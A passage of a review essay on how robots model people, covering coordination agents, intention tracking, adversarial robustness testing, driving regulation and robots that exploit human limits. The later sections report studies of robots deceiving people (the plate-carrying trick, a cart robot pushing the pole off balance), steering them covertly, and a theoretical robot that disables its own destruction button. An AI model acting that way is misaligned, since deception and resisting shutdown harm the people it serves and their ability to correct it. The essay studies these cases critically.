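The newest of these studies, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), varied the kitchens as well as the partners. The agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which is hard to do without anticipating its partner's next move. In tests with 73 people, it scored significantly higher than five other agents, even though four of them had trained in the two test kitchens and it had not. People also rated it as more adaptive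 and less frustrating.

The agent predicted people's movements better than chance, although it had never trained on human play. Its predictions were more accurate in games where the team scored higher, but this doesn't show that better predictions improved teamwork. Skilled players may be easier to predict, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. In a test with unfamiliar AI partners, removing the prediction task clearly lowered the score. Since none of the six agents had trained on human data, the study can't show whether an accurate human model would have improved the result further.

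Carroll and colleagues predicted that training in many kitchens might make self-play agents much better partners for people. Zhang and colleagues report that earlier work found this to be true, though in their own tests adding varied partners improved the results further.

Agents can do without human data more easily in Overcooked than in traffic, because the game's rules are known, both players want the same thing, and a collision only wastes time. Drivers have their own goals, and an agent unprepared for one unusual reaction may injure someone.

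### Language models as human models

Large language models have learned from a lot of text about what people do. A designer could describe a situation in words and ask the model what a person would do next, or have it play the person while a robot trains. This might help the robot handle human goals that nobody thought to list.

*Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025) explores the second idea in digital health, where programs learn how to encourage people to change their behaviour. The paper uses language models to generate participants' responses, so that a program can start learning before it interacts with anyone. It warns that these responses may be less varied than those of real people. The Overcooked studies suggest that this would be a serious weakness in a training partner. The paper treats simulated participants as a way to pick out promising designs, which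 researchers should then test with real people.

A language model may also coordinate better with a copy of itself than with other partners. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human-Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) reports simulations in which two players had 15 steps to complete a task. Two language-model planners succeeded in 60% of runs, and two players trained by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) always succeeded, but a pair with one player of each kind never did. People are also a different kind of partner, so a language-model planner may coordinate poorly with them too. However, each pairing had only ten runs, so the mixed pair's true success rate could be as high as 26%. The mixed pair may also have failed because the player trained by reinforcement learning couldn't adapt.

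Speed is another concern. In *Gaze-supported Large Language Model Framework for Bi-directional Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), people worked with a robot that used either a language model or a fixed script. The two versions did not differ significantly in usability, and some people complained that the language-model version was slow to respond. The study compared ways of running the robot's side of the conversation, so it doesn't show how well language models predict people. But a similar delay could make a prediction useless in traffic.

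### A robot arm that follows changing intentions

Huang, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees*, tested a more detailed human model on a physical robot arm. A person lined up four pairs of electrical connectors in any order, and the arm pushed each pair together. When a push failed, the person had to guide the arm back to the right place by hand.

The robot tracked which part the person was reaching for, and whether the person was working independently or wanted to guide the arm. It updated its probabilities by Bayes' rule 30 times a second, assuming a 99% chance that the person's intention stayed the same between updates. This implies a 26% chance of at least one change per second (1 − 0.99³⁰), so the robot could quickly drop an old belief. It treated a part as being worked on only after that part's probability had stayed above 80% for 2 seconds,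 because a hand often passes over one part on the way to another.

The full system also checks its own inferences. If the robot thinks the person wants to guide it, the arm moves towards their hand. If the hand then goes elsewhere, the arm backs off. Ten people used four versions of the robot, six times each:

| | Autonomous only | Hand-guided only | Both, without self-checking | Both, with self-checking |
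|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 103 s | 64 s | 171 s | 167 s |
| Failed assemblies per trial | 1.84 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Energy the person spent guiding the arm | None | 31.8 J | 13.4 J | 8.9 J |
| Satisfaction (out of 5) | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Trust (out of 5) | 2.6 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Perceived safety (out of 5) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Perceived efficiency (out of 5) | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.7 |

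The full system took more than two and a half times as long as hand guidance, yet people were more satisfied with it and rated it more efficient. They may have been judging how much work they had to do rather than how long the task took. They felt safest when they guided the arm themselves, and some disliked not knowing whether it would avoid them or approach them. Whether the more detailed model made a better partner therefore depends on how much speed, satisfaction and feeling safe each matter in the factory.

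The comparison with the two simpler robots also doesn't isolate the effect of the human model, because the robots differed in other abilities. The autonomous robot, for example, had no way to fix a failed push, so its low ratings may have had little to do with how well it modeled people.

The last two columns make a fairer comparison, because those robots differed only in self-checking. People gave the self-checking robot a significantly higher score for recognising when they wanted to interact with it (4.7 against 3.7 out of 5), and found it less physically tiring. In trials where the robot wrongly inferred that someone wanted to guide it, self-checking cut the energy people used from 20.5 to 9.3 joules, and the time from 202 to 178 seconds. Huang and colleagues give no significance tests for the differences in energy and time. The results are encouraging, but a study with only ten participants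 doesn't establish how much the extra accuracy helps.

### What a decisive comparison would hold fixed

These studies usually changed several things at once. To isolate the effect of accuracy, every robot would need the same planner, abilities and safety monitor. Researchers could then train two kinds of human model, each on a tenth, a third and all of the same set of recordings. Running each model with both a short and a long planning horizon would help detect errors that happen to improve performance, as one did for Swamy and colleagues' robot. Including an agent trained with varied artificial partners would show whether human data were needed at all.

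People behave differently with different robots, so each model would have to predict the same set of actions, drawn from all the sessions. Otherwise a model might look accurate only because its robot made people behave predictably. The researchers would also score predictions separately for the moments when the robot's decision depended on them, as Markkula and Dogar's argument implies they should.

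The team's score alone would not show whether the robot is a better partner, because people make up for a weak partner by doing more themselves. In an Overcooked study for *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people made a larger share of the deliveries when they played with an AI agent, but the team's performance did not visibly change. The researchers would also need to record who did what, how much effort people made and how they felt about the robot. Participants shouldn't know which model they are working with, and the order of the models should vary between participants, as in the human tests for *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026).

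Given the uncertainty in Liang and colleagues' scores, such a study would also need about five times as many games to detect a true 5-point difference reliably. If more accurate human models improved the robots' results only when the planner looked far ahead, designers should improve the planner first. If accuracy helped only when a decision depended on the prediction, they could stop trying to predict everything else.

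## Which human behaviour should a robot be tested against?

Whatever human model a robot uses, its designers have to choose which people, real or simulated, to test it against. This choice can change the result. For example, Inala and colleagues' robot car collided only when real people drove the other car.

Ordinary behaviour is a weak test because serious failures are rare. If one person in 1,000 stretches out an arm in a way that confuses the robot, a test with 100 people has a 90% chance of missing the problem. An adversarial test looks for failures by training a simulated person to make the robot perform badly. This finds plenty of failures, but many involve movements that nobody would make. A designer who fixed all of them might end up with a robot as cautious as one built on a worst-case guarantee.

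### The natural-adversarial frontier

He, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier*, search for failures between these extremes. They start with a simulated person, whose movements they treat as natural, and a robot that has learned to help that person. They then train a new simulated person to maximise

−R(h) − λ × D(h, h₀)

Here h is the new person's policy and h₀ is the original person's. R(h) is the average total reward when the robot works with the new person, D measures how differently the two people move, and λ sets how much that difference counts. The new person tries to make the robot do badly without moving too differently from the original. They ignore the difference in movement when λ is zero and copy the original when λ is very large.

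In an invented example, the person can move in three ways. The table shows the score for each, with the highest score at each λ in bold.

| Movement | Robot's reward | Difference from the original | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 10 | Score, λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves as usual | 100 | 0 | −100 | −100 | **−100** |
| Stretches out an arm early | 30 | 2 | −32 | **−50** | −130 |
| Flails | 0 | 10 | **−10** | −100 | −500 |

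The early stretch is probably the failure most worth fixing, but a designer who tried only λ = 1 and λ = 50 would miss it. He et al. therefore try many values, from 0.00001 to 10, and add more wherever a small change in λ makes the movements suddenly look more natural.

It is hard to write a formula for how natural a movement looks, so a neural network called a discriminator estimates D. It learns to distinguish the new person's movements from the original's, and the penalty on the new person is larger when the two are easier to tell apart. The discriminator's examples of natural movement were 40 recordings of the original simulated person, about 10 minutes in total.

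Each value of λ gives one point on a graph. The horizontal axis shows naturalness, measured by how often the discriminator mistakes the new person's movements for the original's. The vertical axis shows how badly the robot performs, from 0 to 1. A line through the outermost points, called the natural-adversarial frontier, shows the worst failure the search found at each level of naturalness. One frontier took 54 training runs and 648 hours of computing on a single processor core.

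The area under the frontier sums up the robot's robustness in one number, and lower is better. But it gives failures with unnatural movements the same weight as failures with natural ones. A robot that fails completely on the less natural half of the scale and works perfectly on the other half has an area of 0.5, the same as a robot that scores 0.5 everywhere, although the second robot does much worse with people who move normally. He et al. recommend looking at the whole curve as well.

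### Scratching an itch

In the test task, a robot arm had to scratch an itch on a seated person's forearm or upper arm. Only the person knew where the itch was, and the robot lost reward for touching them anywhere else. After standard reinforcement learning, the robot succeeded almost 100% of the time with the simulated person it had trained with. Yet the search found many failures with naturalness scores between 0.4 and 0.8. In some of the failures that He and colleagues show, the robot hits the person's head.

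Eight novices then worked with two versions of the robot in virtual reality, and one of the researchers tried to cause a collision. Neither the novices nor the researcher found a worse failure than the search had found at the same level of naturalness. The researcher found the version with the larger area easier to break, as it started rotating out of control when the researcher stretched out an arm.

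This is encouraging, but eight novices can't cover the range of people a care robot would meet. The researchers had also shown the novices three runs with the original simulated person and asked them to move in a similar way, which made unusual behaviour less likely.

In another test, 15 people compared movements from the search with movements from the virtual-reality sessions. They saw no large difference in how closely each set resembled the original simulated person's movements. This supports using the discriminator to measure resemblance, but "natural" here still means close to a simulated person, who had learned to move by training alongside a robot. He and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend using recordings of real people.

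The discriminator also scores each moment separately, so a series of ordinary poses in a strange order could pass as natural. Using a different measure of naturalness, the researchers found some failures they had missed with the first, so the frontier is not a complete list of what can go wrong.

He and colleagues then compared four ways of training the robot:

| Training | Area under the frontier (lower is better) | Success rate |
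|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 0.630 | 100% |
| With a population of three simulated people | 0.584 | 83% |
| PALM, which learns a compact description of how different people behave | 0.668 | 95% |
| Standard training, then retraining on failures from the search | 0.473 | 100% |

According to the paper's text, the existing methods, population training and PALM, both improve on standard training, but by these figures PALM is slightly worse than standard training on both measures. The difference in area may be noise, since two robots with the same standard training but different random starting points had noticeably different frontiers, and the paper gives no margin of error.

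The researchers picked out the worst failures with naturalness between 0.2 and 0.8, and used those simulated people in 15% of further training. This retraining gave by far the best area without lowering the success rate. However, they used the same kind of search to find the failures and to measure the improvement. The virtual reality tests covered only robots with standard training, so they don't show whether retraining would make the robot safer with real people.

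### Making rare behaviour common

The frontier shows how badly a robot can fail, but not how often it will. Tests of driverless cars can estimate how often they will fail, because researchers have recordings of ordinary traffic. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng et al., 2021) uses simulated drivers that behave like those in recorded traffic most of the time, but has selected drivers make dangerous moves at critical moments. It then corrects the results for how rare those moves are on real roads.

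For example, suppose a driver cuts in sharply in 1 of every 10,000 encounters, and the robot car collides in 2% of those cases and never otherwise. In ordinary traffic, a collision would happen once every 500,000 encounters. If the test makes half of all encounters sharp cut-ins, a collision happens once every 100. The tester multiplies each collision by

(how often the behaviour occurs on the road) / (how often it occurs in the test)

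which is 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 1,000 test encounters there would be about 10 collisions, which count as 0.002 of a collision after the correction. That gives the right answer, 2 per million encounters, from far less driving. *Adversarial Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Change Scenarios* (2020) describes accelerated tests that were 2,000 to 20,000 times faster than simulating ordinary traffic, with the same accuracy.

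The estimate is accurate only if the tester knows how often people do dangerous things. If sharp cut-ins actually happen once in 1,000 encounters, the true collision rate is ten times the estimate. If the recordings contain no example of a behaviour, the tester has no frequency to use for it. The 2020 paper adds that most adversarial methods search only for the most dangerous situation, but testers need to see a variety of risky ones.

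More recent tests let the tester or the software adjust how hostile the other drivers are. *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity* (2025) has such a setting in its title, and the setting seems to play a similar role to λ. In *VP-AutoTest* (2025), which combines real and virtual vehicles, the other drivers become more aggressive when the tested car is coping well. Adjusting the drivers' hostility is a quick way to find the car's limits, but to decide whether a failure at the highest setting needs fixing, an engineer still has to know whether real people ever drive that way.

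### Would a careful driver have crashed?

Regulators have approached this question by asking what a good human driver could have done in the car's place. UN Regulation 157 (2021) covers systems that keep a car in its lane on highways without the driver's help. According to *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024), the regulation separates preventable collisions from unpreventable ones by simulating a skilled and attentive human driver. If the simulated driver also crashes, the collision counts as unpreventable. The car therefore has to handle the behaviour by other people that the simulated driver could handle without crashing.

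The regulation offers two such drivers. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, describe how each responds when another car cuts in:

- The "competent and careful" driver notices the other car once it strays more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. After another 1.15 seconds, this driver brakes hard, but only if a collision is less than 2 seconds away. Braking takes 0.6 seconds to reach its full strength of 7.6 metres per second squared.
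- The Fuzzy Safety Model anticipates danger and brakes in proportion to it, at up to 4 metres per second squared for a developing risk and up to 6 when a crash is imminent.

Suppose the car cutting in is 10 metres per second slower than the car behind. The gap shrinks by 11.5 metres before the first reference driver starts to brake, and by another 9.5 metres while the driver slows to match the other car's speed. A collision therefore counts as unpreventable if the gap is less than 21 metres at the start. If the driver reacted half a second sooner, the limit would be 16 metres, and a robot car would have to avoid a collision in many more cut-ins to meet the regulation.

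To see whether real drivers behave like these models, Olleja and colleagues used 38 near-crashes recorded while volunteers drove in the United States. They removed each driver's emergency braking and let the models respond instead. The first model generally braked later than the drivers had, and crashed in three cases. The second usually braked much earlier than the drivers, possibly because it overreacts to small sideways movements.

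The real drivers avoided every crash partly because the study included only near-crashes. But the 685 dangerous events from which these were chosen included only three crashes, so this selection probably doesn't explain the first model's results. A regulator who used the first model would excuse robot cars for some crashes that ordinary drivers avoid, while one who used the second might demand more caution than careful people show. The study covers only cut-ins in which the real driver braked and didn't steer, and it doesn't cover pedestrians.

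### Who decides what is reasonable?

The newest rules leave much of this decision to manufacturers. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). They require the system to drive at least as well as a competent human driver. One of the two legal texts, draft Regulation 185, will take effect six months after 30 July 2026 unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object (United Nations, 2026).

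The draft global text sets no numerical performance requirements, as the law firm Sidley notes in its analysis, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The manufacturer must present a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the car poses no unreasonable risk. Authorities can then question the evidence or ask for more tests.

The *ADS guidance and interpretation document* from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum, proposes that manufacturers explain what they mean by a competent and careful driver and take national differences into account. They could use a reference driver, a description of good driving behaviour, or both, and the guidance does not presume that any approach is better than the others. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as a possible adoption date.

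There are good reasons for this flexibility. Olleja and colleagues' results show the danger of writing a poor driver model into law, and people drive differently in different countries. But a manufacturer benefits from choosing a benchmark that its car can pass. Two companies could also test against different human behaviour and both report that their cars match a careful driver, and the public would have no way to compare them.

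Whether a robot car should have avoided a collision can depend on how fast the reference driver was going before the danger appeared. Suppose a child runs into the road 15 metres ahead. At 30 miles per hour, a driver with the first model's reaction time and brakes covers more than 15 metres before starting to brake, so the collision looks unpreventable. At 15 miles per hour, the same driver stops in under 13 metres. A careful driver would probably slow down near a school because children do run out, but a test that starts when the child appears doesn't account for this.

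Tests based on typical movement can treat disabled people's movements as abnormal. Someone with a tremor might move in ways that He and colleagues' discriminator was not trained on. It would score those movements as unnatural, and a designer might then dismiss the robot's failures with that person as failures no real person would cause. The UN category of vulnerable road users doesn't solve this problem. UNECE's *Human Factors for Automated Vehicles* defines them by their lack of a protective shell, so the category includes children, wheelchair users and adult cyclists, who may behave differently from one another.

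Weighting by frequency can hide these failures too. If 1% of users have a tremor, and the robot fails with 30% of them but only 0.1% of everyone else, its overall failure rate is only 0.4%. A regulator could require a minimum standard for each group as well as a good average. Testers would then have to collect data from disabled people and children, with safeguards. They could look first for the differences in behaviour that change the outcome, in line with Markkula and Dogar's argument.

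For a robot that physically helps one person at home, the average behaviour of other people hardly matters. The method from He and colleagues could test the robot against that person by using recordings of them as its standard of natural movement. Their discriminator needed only 10 minutes of simulated examples, but a real person would probably have to provide more, including some from days when they are tired or unwell.

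## Do robots that model human limits help people or take advantage of them?

A home robot tuned to one person would learn that person's weaknesses as well as their habits. It can remind them where they put things if they forget, or get them to do more of the work if they believe whatever its movements suggest. The choice between helping people and taking advantage of them arises mainly on the partner view, because the robot picks its actions for the reactions they will produce, and people's errors make some useful reactions easy to produce.

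### What a person infers from one plate

Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, study robots whose objective the person doesn't know and infers from what the robot does. Suppose someone asks a robot for two plates and it comes back with one. The person concludes that carrying plates is hard for the robot and fetches the other one themselves.

In the paper's example, a robot and a person set a table over two rounds. Either can bring up to two plates in a round, but they can't both carry plates in the same round. At the end, each scores a point for every plate on the table, whoever brought it. Bringing u plates in a round costs the carrier

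c × u²

where c is 0.2 for the robot and 0.25 for the person. The robot knows both costs, and the person knows only their own.

A second plate in the same round adds 1 point and 3c in cost. A robot that isn't trying to influence anyone therefore brings two plates if c is below 1/3, one if c is between 1/3 and 1, and none if c is higher. The paper assumes that when both costs are below 1/3 and both parties know it, the robot does the carrying. What the robot should do otherwise depends on its human model:

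| Human model | What the robot assumes | Robot brings | Person brings | Robot's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | The person already knows the robot's cost | 2, then 2 | Nothing | 2.4 | 4 |
| Optimistic | The robot can make the person believe anything | Nothing | 2, then 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Trusting | The person learns from the robot's actions and doesn't suspect a motive behind them | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
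| Rational, with little idea of the robot's cost | The person knows the robot may be trying to influence them | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Rational, expecting a low cost | The same | 2, then 2 | Nothing | 2.4 | 4 |

The trusting person reasons that a robot with a cost below 1/3 would have brought two plates, so this robot's cost must be between 1/3 and 1. They expect little more help and bring two plates themselves. The robot gains 0.4 points compared with doing all the work, the person loses 2, and the table ends up one plate short.

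A rational person allows for the trick, which benefits the robot whenever 3 − c is more than 4 − 8c, or c is above 1/7. When the robot brings one plate, they can therefore infer only that the cost is between 1/7 and 1. If they began with no idea of the cost, their average estimate is now 4/7. This is still above 1/3, so they carry the plates anyway. If they had good reason to expect a low cost, their estimate is only 0.22, and they leave the work to the robot. The trick then gains the robot nothing, so it brings all four plates. A trusting person with the same expectations rules out every cost below 1/3, and their estimate rises to 0.43.

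The robot's best plan is therefore to mislead the trusting person in both cases, but to mislead the rational person only when they know too little about the robot. This means that suspicion or good information alone isn't enough to protect someone.

### Knocking over the pole

A misleading action doesn't always leave the person worse off. In a simulation by Losey and Sadigh, a robot and a person pushed a table towards a goal. The robot with the trusting model first pulled the table the wrong way, which convinced the person that it wouldn't put in much effort. The person took over, and both ended up with lower costs than under the conservative or optimistic model. But the simulated person had initially underestimated the robot's cost of effort by a factor of about 50, so part of what the pull conveyed was true. When simulated people didn't learn from the robot's actions, pulling the table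 away could do worse than either of the other models.

Losey and Sadigh then asked ten people to balance a simulated pole on a cart, using a keyboard, while a robot also pushed the cart. The robot's reward depended partly on how much the person took part. Such a reward could be useful in rehabilitation, where patients who get too much help may stop doing the work themselves. One robot always pushed the pole towards upright. The other, inspired by the trusting model, started by pushing it off balance. Everyone did five trials with each robot.

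People spent significantly more of the time controlling the cart with the second robot, but the pole stayed up for significantly less of the time. They felt they understood both robots about equally well. Their agreement that the robot wanted the pole upright fell from 5.60 out of 7 with the first robot to 3.45 with the second, although both robots had that aim.

The extra effort is weak evidence that people acted on a false belief, because a pole that has just lost its balance needs more correction whatever the person thinks of the robot. The study also can't show whether people worked out the robot's aim during the five trials. The paper doesn't report how their behaviour changed over those trials, and people still misjudged the aim in the survey.

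### Staying ahead of people who learn

Longer experiments suggest that people catch on to a trick that never changes. In the repeated driving study from the partner view (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022, *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*), a leader-follower car lost its influence over the course of 36 encounters. Apart from a penalty for collisions, the car's only objective was to slow the other driver down, so people had good reason to resist.

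To fix this, the researchers made the robot less predictable. They tested it with a drone that crossed the paths of 11 people as they walked around a room, 25 times with each version. One version always gave way at the same distance. The other sometimes gave way early and sometimes late, which kept people unsure whether it was trying to avoid them. The second version spent significantly less time backing away, but it gained the right of way by leaving people uncertain about their own safety.

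*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* tested a later car that modelled how drivers adapt to it. The car was still slowing people down after 30 encounters on a simulated highway. The 20 participants found it less predictable than a leader-follower car and felt they had to change their driving more. The analysis appears to treat all 600 trials in each setting as independent, which overstates the evidence from 20 people. Even so, the results suggest that experience may not protect people from a robot that models how they learn.

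### Steering someone past the doughnut shop

The same kind of knowledge can help the person it describes. Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022), in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, model a "centaur", a team of one person and one AI that acts as a single decision-maker. The AI proposes each action, and the person either allows it or overrides it, which takes some effort. They override when

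value of their own choice − value of the AI's choice > effort of overriding

Both values come from the person's own view of the task, which may be mistaken. The AI infers the person's bias and the effort from what they override.

In the main example, someone who wants to eat healthily asks their car to drive them to a vegan restaurant. The shortest route passes a doughnut shop. A reward that is t steps away feels to them like

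reward / (1 + γt)

The simulation used γ = 7.5. Suppose a doughnut is worth 6, the vegan meal is worth 10, and the restaurant is three steps beyond the shop.

| Distance to the doughnut shop | How much the doughnut feels worth | How much the vegan meal feels worth |
|---|---|---|
| 9 steps | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 1 step | 0.71 | 0.32 |

The person prefers the vegan meal when far away but takes the wheel when near the shop. After this happened, the simulated AI learned to take a detour that avoided the shop and added two steps.

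The detour worked only when the effort of overriding the AI was between about 0.2 and 0.4. Below that range, the person always took over and got the doughnut. Above it, the car could drive straight past the shop because stopping it was too much trouble. The simulated person also judged the detour as if the AI would agree with them from the next step onwards. The AI therefore corrected the person's weakness for doughnuts partly by relying on two other weaknesses, their reluctance to make the effort of overriding it and their assumption that it would soon agree with them.

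In a second simulation, the person greatly overestimated how often their moves would fail. The AI inferred this in about ten steps, and the team then did better than either the person alone or an AI that ignored the bias. In a reversed version, the AI had the false beliefs and the person had the true ones. The AI learned which actions the person would allow, and the team did about as well as the person alone.

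No people took part, and the researchers decided in advance which party was right. They judge decisions against an "objective" description of the task, which they say even the designer usually doesn't know. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that an observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether someone is a vegan with weak willpower or a person who likes doughnuts. The detour is easier to justify here because the person had asked for help, but it still puts their earlier request ahead of what they want ten minutes later.

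### Keeping a person's options open

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose that a robot shouldn't try to guess what someone wants at all. It should keep many goals within their reach. They measure one person's power as

power = log₂ Σ C(g)²

where the sum covers every goal g the person might have, and C(g) is the chance that they would reach g if they wanted it, reduced for delay. (The exponent can be any number above 1, but the paper argues for 2.) Four goals that the person can reach immediately and with certainty give log₂ 4, or 2 bits.

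To estimate C(g), the robot needs a model of how people with a given goal act. The paper suggests a mix of habit and noisy-rational choice. Suppose a robot offers a menu whose options each meet a different goal. The person gains 1 unit for picking the option they want, and β = 2.

| Options on the menu | Chance that the person picks the one they want | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits |
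| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 bits |

A menu of about six options is best, because the extra mistakes people make with a longer menu outweigh its benefits. The robot also sometimes asks for confirmation to guard against mistakes. In the paper's example, if people give or confirm the wrong order 10% of the time and care only slightly about delay, the best policy is to check once before acting.

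People's errors lower this robot's score, so it does better when it reduces them. If β varies with the situation, it can raise its score by putting people in situations where they choose well. It also gets no reward for saving its own effort, so it would gain nothing from getting someone else to carry the plates.

When several people are involved, the formula gives the most weight to those with the least power. At one setting, if four people have 1 bit of power each, nothing the robot does for three of them can make up for taking the fourth person's only bit.

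The proposal requires a good model of how the world works, a list of goals people might have, and a model of how they would pursue each one. If any of these is wrong, the robot may take power away from people while calculating that it is giving them more. To limit this risk, the proposal has the robot favour actions that score well without always choosing the highest-scoring one.

The objective can also lead the robot to act against the people it serves. In one of the paper's small examples, the robot usually lets a person pause it but disables a button that would destroy it, because permanently losing its help would leave the person with less power. Heitzig and Potham also acknowledge that the robot might give people false beliefs about each other if this helped them coordinate, and suggest that a penalty for such beliefs could discourage this.

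So far the evidence consists of proofs and calculations for very simple cases. The proof that the robot would openly commit to a plan assumes a perfectly rational person. Heitzig and Potham have not tested the objective with people, and they call for independent attempts to find its flaws.

### When is influence acceptable?

*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* argues that influence is inevitable, since even a car that always yields changes how people drive. This is a good reason for designers to consider how a robot's behaviour affects people, but it doesn't excuse deception. The plate-carrying robot could have avoided creating a false belief by bringing two plates. The paper also defines influence as a change in someone's behaviour that raises the robot's reward, so a robot can meet the definition whether or not the person benefits.

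On a stricter view, influence is acceptable only if it serves the person's goals or if the robot discloses it. Influence can meet one condition without meeting the other. The doughnut detour serves a goal the person stated, but the car doesn't tell them about the detour. A drone could announce that it may not give way, but that wouldn't help the people in its path. The plate trick fails both conditions, and it stops working once the person knows about it. A rehabilitation robot might meet both. A therapist could explain that the robot will sometimes make an exercise harder, and the patient could agree to this in advance.

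A robot that reveals its abilities can lower the team's score even when it and the person want the same thing. In *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?*, Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey (2023) had 13 people build towers of blocks with a robot arm that could lift either every block or only the small ones. The team gained 0.5 points when the person and the robot chose matching blocks, lost 0.5 when they didn't, and gained 0.1 for each tall block. If the robot shows its ability by placing a tall block on the person's small one, the team scores 0.9 points less in that round than with two small blocks. Each later round with two tall blocks gains only 0.2 points more than one with two small blocks. The team would need five such rounds to make up the loss, but the towers had only six blocks in total.

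People scored significantly higher with a robot arm that chose the same blocks whatever its ability than with one whose choices revealed its ability. They guessed the first robot's ability correctly only 48% of the time, compared with 75% for the second, and had no clear preference between the two. An online driving study with 30 people gave similar results. But both studies compared only robots that communicated through their actions. The arm could easily have said "I can only lift small blocks" before the first round.

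Telling a person what a robot can do won't always convince them. Çelikok and colleagues describe a rover whose sensor works better than its human partner believes. The rover can identify good rocks from a distance, but the person won't let it collect them without more evidence. Gathering enough readings to convince the person could take longer than driving to every rock, so a designer in a hurry might be tempted to mislead them.

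The most cautious position is that a robot should never rely on people's errors. The conservative plate-carrying robot follows this rule, and the person gets 4 points instead of 2. But a robot that treats people as perfectly rational can't allow for their limits. A car that ignored its passenger's weakness for doughnuts would drive straight towards the shop, and the passenger would take the wheel. Çelikok and colleagues also cite research in which people sometimes did better with imperfect advice because the best advice was too hard to follow.

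A more workable rule would let a robot plan around a person's error but not depend on the person continuing to make it. This rule forbids the plate trick but allows the doughnut detour if the passenger knows about it and can easily cancel it.

### Correct the error and see who gains

This rule suggests that designers can test a robot in simulation by removing the person's error and comparing the results. If the trusting person learns the robot's true cost, the robot's score falls from 2.8 to 2.4 and the person's rises from 2 to 4, so the robot was gaining from the mistake. If the passenger stops overvaluing the nearest reward, the car can take the direct route. The passenger still gets the vegan meal, two steps sooner, and the AI scores higher too.

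With real people, researchers could correct the error by explaining what the robot does and why. Participants would first write down what they want from the task, and researchers would then give the explanation to a randomly chosen half. If the informed group reached its own goals as often as the uninformed group, the robot didn't need secrecy to help. If the informed group did better by its own standards while the robot's reward fell, the robot had been manipulating people who lacked the explanation.

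The case is hard if both results get worse, for example because informed patients practise less. Secrecy would then have some benefit, and the researchers would have to ask whether patients would agree in advance to a robot that sometimes misleads them. They would also need to measure the benefit directly. The pole-balancing study recorded people's effort, but not whether they later balanced the pole better on their own.

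Participants should record their goals at the start, because months with a robot may change what they want, which makes asking for their approval afterwards less reliable. A comparison group without the robot would show how much goals change anyway.

Researchers should also vary how much effort it takes to refuse. If passengers accept a detour when cancelling it means taking the wheel, but reject it when they only have to press a button, the car was relying on their reluctance to intervene. Çelikok and colleagues' simulated passenger behaved this way, and always took over once the effort was low enough.
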